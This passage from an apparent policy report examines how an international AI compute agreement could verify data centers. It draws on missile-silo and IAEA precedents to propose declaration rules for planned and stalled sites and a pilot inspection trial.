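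A state with too few chips might still find this worthwhile. China has plenty of electricity and builders but not enough advanced chips, so an empty building there uses fewer scarce resources than the table suggests. But overbuilding by local officials is a simpler explanation for idle buildings there.

Exaggeration that takes little effort should work mainly on people who count announcements. It could mislead investors, journalists and politicians who repeat a headline figure, and some of them influence policy. The Soviet air show influenced Washington partly because the Air Force and its supporters in Congress already wanted more bombers.

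### How many of China's silos contain missiles

The best modern comparison is a dispute over missile silos in northern China, where researchers outside government found three fields of new silos in 2021. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) described the first field, near Yumen, which had 120 silos spread across 700 square miles, each about 3 kilometers from its nearest neighbors. Eveleth spotted them on commercial satellite images by the distinctive shelters that covered the construction sites.

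The images showed the silos but not what China planned to put in them. Lewis leaned strongly toward the view that China was building more silos than missiles, to complicate an American attack. Eveleth was neutral. Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* quotes the political scientist Vipin Narang, who similarly said that China didn't have to fill every silo and could move missiles between them.

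In the late 1970s, the United States planned to build 4,600 shelters for 200 MX missiles, 23 for each missile, and to move the missiles among them. The Soviet Union would then have had to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying the missiles. China reportedly studied the idea in the 1980s but decided instead to dig shallow holes and disguise them as silos.

The New York Times' *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China* (2021) raised the possibility that the silos were an expensive negotiating ploy, because China was clearly building them where others would discover them. Cameron reports that a US State Department spokesperson doubted the shell-game theory because China was expanding its ability to make warhead material. Cameron concluded that public evidence couldn't settle the dispute.

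Five years later, how many of the silos hold missiles is only partly known. Kristensen and colleagues count 320 silos in China's three fields, and the Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them. If so, at least 31% contain missiles, far more than the one in 23 under the American plan. Almost 220 may still be empty.

Kristensen and colleagues examined images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading of missiles. In the spring of 2024, they saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, but the covers were too low for crews to load missiles underneath. The crews were probably repairing lids. US intelligence had reported that corruption in China's missile forces had left some silos with lids that didn't work properly, so a tracker could have correctly counted a silo that couldn't launch a missile.

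Another clue comes from counting missiles separately from launchers, as some compute trackers count chips separately from buildings. The Pentagon estimates that China has 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles, which leaves at least 150 launchers empty. Kristensen and colleagues think China may still be making missiles for them, in which case the empty silos would be unfinished rather than decoys.

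China's own statements have revealed little about the silos. Jutarnji list's *FOTO Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026) ("After years of speculation, China admits for the first time what it keeps in the silos") reported in September 2026 that a source tied to the Chinese state had discussed the project publicly for the first time since 2021. The long silence suggests that China was not trying to impress anyone, although a government that expects satellites to find its silos may not need to announce them.

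Drawing on Chinese-language sources, Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China expanded its nuclear force mainly because it feared a US attack could destroy the small one it had. Empty silos would protect the full ones from such an attack, even if everybody knows that some are empty, because the attacker couldn't tell which to skip.

An empty data center might offer such protection in a war, since data centers can be targets, as Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in the UAE show. In peacetime it offers none and is useful only if it fools someone, so a state has less reason to build decoy data centers than decoy silos.

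But an outside observer faces almost the same problem. Researchers counted the silos within months, and five years later they still can't see how many are full. Similarly, a satellite image of a data center's shell doesn't show how many chips are inside.

### Capacity behind a stalled or civilian label

A state that wanted to hide computing capacity could put it at a site that trackers list as stalled or canceled. Such a site may already have a building and a grid connection. Both would have an innocent explanation if a real developer had abandoned the project.

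Trackers also give little attention to canceled projects. Even for the well-known campus in Abu Dhabi, Epoch AI's latest sharp image was a year old in November 2026, and few customers would pay for images of a site they believe is empty. A tracker who deletes a canceled project from the list may never look at it again.

The state could instead run the capacity openly and lie about its purpose. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why this works better for some technologies than for others. They consider how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, which they call "integration". Integration matters because inspectors examining a widely used technology can learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

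Vaynman and Volpe use four attributes to judge how distinguishable a technology is. AI data centers rate poorly on all four if the aim is to identify military use.

| Attribute | An easier case from arms control | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Warships have heavy armor and large guns | The same chips and cooling serve either use |
| Development | Builders made warships and merchant ships differently | The same contractors and suppliers build for both |
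| Deployment | Missile silos were at isolated ranges, away from civilian launch sites | Both uses suit any site with enough power |
| Speed of conversion | Refitting a merchant ship takes time | An operator can load different software |

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 military technologies. States failed to reach agreements on almost every technology that was both hard to distinguish and widely used, a combination they call the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons were one example. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it couldn't verify a comprehensive ban because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. Nuclear technology is just as hard to distinguish, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but states accepted inspections of it. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this partly to its narrow range of uses, since an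 inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone and think attempts to control it will face insurmountable challenges. However, they have in mind agreements on military uses of AI, where the evidence is in the software. An agreement that limited total computing capacity wouldn't need to separate military from civilian use. A monitor would only have to find and count the chips, so a state couldn't hide capacity by labeling it civilian.

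*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the same theory to computing clusters and reaches a less pessimistic conclusion. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is an industrial site that needs power, cooling and networking, so in that respect it resembles a missile silo. But the same cluster may serve research, commercial products and the military. It seems right to me, as a matter of logic, that a large data center's purpose is easy to hide even though the site itself is not.

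### How much a state could hide

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how data centers become harder to detect as they get smaller. Its figures assume chips about as efficient as the H100.

| Computing capacity | Approximate power | What an observer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 100 MW | Enough that hiding it is difficult, though not impossible |
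| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too large for an ordinary building of that size |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-meter container |

Satellite images seem to become unreliable for detecting data centers below about 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automatic classifier that found every data center above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The analysis also used sites that nobody was trying to hide. They think deliberate concealment could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

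The limit also rises as chips improve. At the ratio of compute to power that Epoch AI projects for Stargate's campus in Milam County, 10 MW would support about 29,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. A state with access to the newest chips could therefore hide almost three times as much computing capacity in a building that draws the same power.

A state could also divide the chips among several buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would draw about 6 MW, roughly the same as 5,500 American homes. Developers are getting better at training one AI model across distant sites. If they can do this at large scale, 20 such clusters could do the work of one data center with 100,000 chips, though somewhat less efficiently.

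A hundred thousand H100-equivalents is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. A state couldn't secretly match the largest AI data centers this way, but it could break an agreement with a low limit.

### Why false projects make hidden ones harder to find

Suppose a monitor has a list of 1,000 stalled sites in a rival state, and 5 of them are secretly active. A check, perhaps a thermal image, flags 90% of active sites and wrongly flags 5% of idle ones. On average, it would flag about 50 idle sites and only 4 or 5 active ones.

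The check should flag 4 or 5 of the 5 active sites (90% of 5 is 4.5), but it will also flag about 50 of the 995 idle ones (5% of 995). The monitor then gets about 54 alarms, of which only 8% are true. Investigators who visited the flagged sites in random order would usually find several idle buildings in a row, and they might conclude that the check was useless.

If the monitor first removes 900 sites that are definitely idle, the check still flags 4 or 5 active sites but wrongly flags only about 5 of the 95 remaining idle ones. About half of the flagged sites are now active, although the check is no more accurate than before.

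| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check on 1,000 sites | 4.5 | 49.8 | 8% |
| One check on 100 sites | 4.5 | 4.8 | 49% |
| Two independent checks on 1,000 sites | 4.1 | 2.5 | 62% |

Removing false projects from the list corrects the total and also lets the monitor spend its time on the sites that could matter.

The last row shows the alternative of applying a second check, with the same accuracy, to the 54 flagged sites. This would remove most of the false alarms but miss slightly more of the active sites. The second check has to use different evidence, though. If a building is warm because it houses ordinary servers, a second thermal image will be wrong for the same reason as the first. Power records or chip purchases would be more useful.

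The monitor also has to be careful about which sites it removes. If it removed 900 at random, it would probably remove 4 or 5 of the active ones. It can safely drop a site that is still bare ground, because no chips can be running there. But it can't safely drop a site because of an official statement that the project is canceled, since the government making the statement may be hiding something.

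A state could try to create this confusion on purpose, but it would be expensive. Press releases alone wouldn't help, since one image of each site would show an empty field. At $2–3 billion per gigawatt, 900 shells of 100 MW each would cost $180–270 billion. Abandoned commercial projects could provide some of the same cover for free, so a government with a concealment program would probably do better to exploit a failed building boom than to build its own decoys.

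### Why hiding a large site may fail anyway

A 100 MW data center needs a substation and power lines, or a large set of generators, and it gives off a lot of heat. A thermal camera like the one SynMax flew over Vineland, New Jersey, could reveal that a data center officially reported as abandoned is running, because an unused building should not be warm.

Claiming that a project has stalled can make hidden computing easier to detect, because running fans and a full parking lot would show that the site is in use. Those signs attract no suspicion at a data center that is openly operating. A state might therefore prefer to hide its computing in an ordinary commercial data center, which would make stalled projects much less important than they first appear.

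The state also has to obtain the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its data to the companies that own them. Outsiders can probably trace many of the rest, which leaves perhaps a million unaccounted for. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging. A large diversion of new chips would involve suppliers, shippers and customs officials, any of whom might reveal it.

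Staff might also reveal a hidden cluster, because people have to install tens of thousands of chips, maintain the cooling and write the software. A small site needs fewer people, but a state that divides one large cluster among 20 buildings loses that advantage because it has to staff all of them.

Intelligence services can also use sources that are not public. The Pentagon reported that China had loaded more than 100 missile silos when commercial images showed no widespread loading. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) suggests that the assessment may have come from human sources or intercepted communications. If intelligence services can learn what is inside a missile silo, they may be able to learn what is inside a data center with hundreds of employees and commercial suppliers.

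This is a strong argument against a hidden gigawatt cluster but a weaker one against a hidden 50 MW cluster. A million untraced chips would fill ten clusters of 100,000. The low and high estimates of chip smuggling into China alone differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so counting chips can't yet rule out a hidden cluster there.

Secret intelligence isn't a complete answer either, since the forecasters who wrongly predicted a missile gap had access to it. Kristensen and colleagues warn that US statements about Chinese forces rarely come with evidence and can reflect worst-case thinking. A government that relied on secret sources might be right about a hidden data center and still fail to convince its allies.

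### What would settle the argument

Cameron asks analysts of China's silos to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. The physicist James Acton did so in 2021. He doubted that China would fill all the silos, partly because its supply of warhead material was limited, but said that proof of new production would make him reconsider. People who disagree about data centers could do the same.

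Supporting the prediction that states will exaggerate their capacity would require evidence that a government changed its budget, export controls or negotiating position because of a rival's capacity that never existed. It would also require evidence that the rival government intended this, since developers inflate announcements for their own reasons. A skeptic would have to show that governments base such decisions on the data centers rivals have built and can supply with chips. Public statements alone wouldn't show which figures governments use, because officials may cite an alarming headline while planning from a lower figure.

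Those worried about concealment would have to show how enough chips and power could plausibly reach a site that still looks idle. One confirmed site would prove that concealment is possible, but not that it is common or that larger sites could escape notice.

Their opponents need to show that detection works against someone who is trying to hide, not just that it finds ordinary data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten say the effects of active concealment are very uncertain. A useful test would be to give analysts a list of 100 apparently idle sites, a few of which were secretly running with their owners' cooperation. The results would replace the 90% and 5% in the example above with measured rates. If the analysts found every 100 MW site but missed most of the 20 MW sites, each side would be right about a different size of data center.

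## What declarations and inspections could settle

A government could find out in a day whether a building in its country that looks inactive is abandoned, unfinished or secretly in use, which can take an outside analyst months. A declaration is a state's formal statement, under an agreement, of the facilities or equipment it has, which inspectors can then check. Declarations and inspections together could settle the status of most stalled sites, but only if the agreement covers buildings as well as chips, and the main proposals mostly cover chips.

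### What the proposals would have states declare

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft. It would ban large training runs and require states to keep nearly all their AI chips in monitored facilities. The rules cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, and would then have to update it at least every 90 days. States would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

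The draft agreement's article on declarations does not require states to declare a building with no chips in it, so a monitor might first hear of a new data center two weeks before the chips arrive. This gap matters because the agreement could itself lead to unfinished sites. Scher and colleagues expect that states may have to build more data centers to house the chips they bring together.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers requiring states to declare every data center above about 5 MW. It objects that the list would include classified government sites and many buildings with no AI chips, and that inspectors would end up looking for chips anyway. The paper instead favors tracking chips from the factory onward, with a registry and visits to check random samples. It still concludes that an agreement should include monitoring of construction, but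 offers no rules for it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* comes closest to dealing with unbuilt capacity. It borrows design information verification, in which International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit a nuclear plant during construction to check that it matches the plans. At a data center, inspectors would look for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. The paper treats these visits as a supplement to stronger methods. The visits could also record how much of a campus has been built, though the paper doesn't suggest this.

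*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) suggests also checking declarations against the electricity grid. If a state declares 40 data centers but its power lines lead to a 41st large user, the monitor should ask what that user is. Grid maps are sensitive, so the two governments might let a secure computer compare the declarations with the monitor's estimates without showing either side the other's data. The paper warns that the answers could still leak secrets. The monitor could choose its questions to locate other important power users, and the host could learn how much the monitor already knew.

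Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals, including all of the above, into 34 types. Seven of the proposals include a registry of chip locations, but none of the 34 types is a duty to declare planned or unfinished sites. Smuggling has already hidden many chips, and an empty building with a power connection is an obvious place to install them. If an agreement tracked every chip, an empty building would be harmless, and it would be reasonable to leave out the duty to declare it.

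### Iran and the date of a decision

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with unfinished sites for decades. Under the IAEA's original rule, from 1976, a state normally had to provide a new plant's design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could lawfully build for years without telling anyone. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991, the agency's board tightened the rule. Modified Code 3.1, as the new version is called, requires a state to give notice as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorizes construction.

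Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 in February 2003. In March 2007, after the United Nations Security Council imposed new sanctions, Iran announced that it was going back to the 1976 rule. The IAEA replied that neither side could change the arrangement alone.

In September 2009, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed the site publicly. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, after it had abandoned the new rule, and that no nuclear material was due there within 180 days. The IAEA considered the new rule still in force, and had information that design work had begun in 2006, when Iran still accepted that the rule applied.

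This dispute shows two weaknesses that a data center agreement should avoid. First, a state must not be able to drop the notice rule on its own. Second, the deadline should depend on something easier to date than a decision, such as a contract or a cleared field, because outsiders can't observe when a decision was made and officials can give a convenient date.

The IAEA also asks about less definite plans. Under its Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access, states report their general ten-year plans for the nuclear fuel industry once the relevant authorities have approved them. These plans help inspectors judge whether later construction makes sense.

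The protocol also distinguishes between closed-down and decommissioned plants. A closed-down plant has stopped operating and no longer holds nuclear material. It becomes decommissioned only when the equipment it needs to work has been removed or disabled, so an official statement that a plant has closed does not show that it has been decommissioned.

### Counting empty launchers

New START, the US-Russian arms treaty that expired in February 2026, had two limits that would suit data centers well. Each country could have up to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. The US Air Force took the missiles out of 50 silos but kept the silos in working order. Those silos no longer counted toward the 700 but still counted toward the 800, because the Air Force could have put the missiles back.

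Some of the treaty's counting rules favored simplicity over accuracy. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) explains that the treaty counted each nuclear bomber as carrying one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. Both sides accepted this inaccurate count, which was easy to check.

Morić and Korda propose replacing on-site inspections with what they call cooperative technical means. A state would open its silo doors as a satellite passed over, to show which silos held missiles. It could also display the warheads on a missile, which would establish the maximum number even if some were decoys. The owner of a data center could similarly show that it was unused by leaving the places for its cooling units empty, since 100 MW of chips can't run in a building that can't get rid of the heat.

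### Rules for planned and stalled data centers

The following rules, with illustrative numbers, are this report's own adaptation of nuclear practice and do not appear in any of the proposals above. They would apply to any data center designed for at least 10 MW of IT power, whatever its stated purpose, because an owner can change the purpose later. The chip registry would cover smaller sites.

| Question | Rule for data centers | Nuclear model |
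|---|---|---|
| When must a state declare a project? | Within 30 days of the first power contract, building permit, major equipment order or land clearing | Modified Code 3.1 |
| What about vaguer plans? | The state lists them once a year, and they count as zero | Additional Protocol |
| How does an empty shell count? | By the power it could use today, toward a higher limit that also includes running sites | New START |
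| What confirms a cancellation? | Removal of the cooling or the power connection, or proof that neither was ever there | Decommissioning |
| What triggers a visit? | Completion of a building, or a conflict between the declaration and other evidence | Design checks and inspections |

The first rule would leave out Data City, a 5 GW Texas campus that is little more than an announcement, unless its developer had already signed an agreement or placed an order. Each of the four triggers leaves evidence that someone other than the developer can date. A request to join a utility's queue is not one of the triggers, because developers file too many.

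An empty building needs a more careful definition than an empty silo, since it may be anything from a bare hall to a site waiting only for chips. A simple formula can tell them apart:

*Ready capacity = the smaller of the IT power the connection can supply and the IT power the cooling can support, minus the power of the chips already installed*

A shell without cooling therefore has a ready capacity of zero, even if it has a large substation. The state still declares the shell, and the monitor checks from time to time whether cooling has arrived.

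Counting in megawatts avoids disputes over which chips the owner might install. The same 100 MW shell could hold about 48,000 H100-equivalents with chips like those at Horinger, or 290,000 with those expected in Milam County. An inspector can check its power capacity before any chips are installed. Limits set in megawatts would need revising as chips improved.

A paused project would stay on the list. After a year without work, the state would have to confirm the pause or begin canceling the project. The shell of a canceled project would stay on a list of sites to photograph occasionally, because its owner could put the equipment back.

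Inspectors would routinely visit each finished building once. They would return if a supposedly empty building gave off heat or drew substantial power, if chips arrived without notice, or if an update was overdue. Visible cooling well above the declared amount would also be a reason to visit, though a discrepancy smaller than a factor of 1.4 might just be the analyst's error.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a timetable for these further visits. A state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If the agreement's council then calls for a challenge inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. Each country can receive at most 20 such inspections a year. At that rate, visiting the 54 flagged sites in the earlier example of a hidden program would take almost three years, so it helps to rule out the obviously idle ones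 first.

The draft requires the council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, so either could veto a visit to its own territory. Visits to buildings that a state has declared empty should therefore be automatic, with no vote.

### Redfield stalls at 200 MW

Suppose the developer of Redfield, the hypothetical 1 GW campus, plans ten buildings with 100 MW of IT power each but secures power for only four. Two are running when the main tenant leaves and work stops. The third has cooling and a live power connection but no chips, the fourth is a bare shell, and construction never started on the other six.

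| Event | Running | Ready | Declared but not counted | Vague plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | 0 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Power contract for four buildings | 0 MW | 0 MW | 400 MW | 600 MW |
| Work stops | 200 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW | 600 MW |
| Developer cancels the rest and removes the third building's cooling | 200 MW | 0 MW | 200 MW | 0 MW |

When work stops, Redfield counts as 200 MW toward the limit on running capacity and 300 MW toward the higher limit. A tracker relying on the press release would still count 1,000 MW.

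The table also shows the monitor where to look. Satellite images are enough to check the six empty plots, and the fourth building as long as it has no cooling. Only the third building could secretly start work. With chips like Abilene's, it could hold 124,000 H100-equivalents, enough to matter under a strict agreement. An inspector could walk through the hall and confirm that it was empty without learning anything about the two buildings next door.

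If the developer later finds a new tenant, the state reports the change and gives notice of the chips. The third building's 100 MW moves from ready to running, and the higher total stays the same.

These rules can't reveal a site that a state never declared, but honest declarations of other sites would make the search easier by explaining most of the suspicious buildings.

### A trial before any treaty

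Governments could test how well declarations and inspections would work without a treaty. Scher and colleagues recommend funding pilot projects that use public sources and satellite data, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also calls for pilots. Britain and Norway set a precedent in nuclear arms control in 2009, when they staged a mock inspection of the dismantling of a nuclear weapon, with Norway playing the nuclear power.

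A trial for data centers, again an original design, could run as follows.

1. A host government and several companies give a neutral referee a long list of sites. The referee draws 120 at random, 20 from each of six stages: announced, under construction, bare shell, ready, running, and paused or canceled.
2. Teams of analysts use only public sources. For each site, they submit a sealed estimate of its stage and its running and ready capacity on a fixed date, with a range for each capacity.
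3. The teams then see the host's declarations and may revise their estimates. For a few sites that the referee has chosen, the declarations are deliberately false.
4. Inspectors visit some of the sites, and the teams revise once more.
5. The host gives the referee meter readings, photographs and chip inventories, and the referee scores every round.

The referee could use the measures described earlier for scoring trackers, such as the error in megawatts, but would report them separately for each stage. Analysts will probably do very well on bare land and much worse at telling a ready building from a running one, and a single average would hide that difference, which is the most useful result. Comparing the rounds would also show how much a declaration or a visit improves on a satellite image. If visits barely changed the estimates for bare shells, a treaty could do without visits to those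 sites.

Twenty sites per stage is enough to reveal a serious weakness but not to prove that a method is reliable. If the analysts got all 20 paused sites right, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they got 60 out of 60 right, it could still be as high as about 5%.

The analysts also need a separate test of whether they can find sites missing from their lists. The host could name a region, ask them to find every data center there above 10 MW, and then reveal the full list. The Federation of American Scientists has shown that free images can expose a false construction claim at a known site, but finding an unknown site requires a different skill.

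The trial's main limitation is that its host would be cooperative. False declarations would test whether analysts believe what they read, but not whether they can find a data center that a government has spent years hiding, with its own power supply and carefully chosen staff. Even the region test would cover only sites that the host was willing to reveal. The trial's error rates would therefore be a minimum for a hostile state. They would also vary by country, and results from Texas, with its permits and grid records, would be too optimistic for Abu Dhabi.

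### Secrets, changed plans and targets

Companies would object that a list of paused projects is commercially valuable, since an investor would pay well to learn that a campus was paused while its developer was still promising to open on time. The IAEA faces a similar problem. Its agreements require it to protect commercial secrets, and Scher and colleagues report that its staff face criminal penalties for leaks. A declaration could also leave out the tenant's name and the price of the chips, and the monitor could publish only national totals. These precautions would reduce the risk of a leak but not remove it. Inspecting empty buildings should be the least contentious part, because they contain little that a company would need to protect.

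Plans also change for honest reasons, as Microsoft's did when it dropped its leases. If declarations of planned sites were binding, states would often break them. States should therefore be free to revise these declarations, as they can the IAEA's ten-year plans, but failing to report a change would be a violation. Revising plans every week to confuse the monitor would achieve little, because only equipment already on site counts toward the limits.

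Security is a harder problem, because an enemy could use a list of data centers to choose targets. Iran has already attacked two in the UAE. Keeping the list secret would help. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with the coordinates of their nuclear forces, which they exchanged under a classified part of the 1991 START treaty. A rival's intelligence service would probably learn little from a declaration of the largest sites, but it could learn a great deal about smaller sites or those inside mountains.

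Some data centers also serve armies and spy agencies, which won't welcome foreign inspectors. Harack and colleagues advise states to build AI data centers away from other sensitive equipment. This is good advice for new sites, but it comes too late for many existing ones. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, although they admit that other states might consider this unfair.

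A state may also refuse visits. Russia suspended its participation in New START and opposes intrusive inspections. Morić and Korda note that the United States and the Soviet Union observed an earlier treaty, SALT II, until 1986 without on-site inspections, relying on satellites and other intelligence. A data center agreement could do the same. A monitor could still use satellite images to confirm empty plots and most shells that lack cooling. It would have to assume that every ready building was full of chips, so at Redfield it would record 300 MW as running instead of 200 MW.
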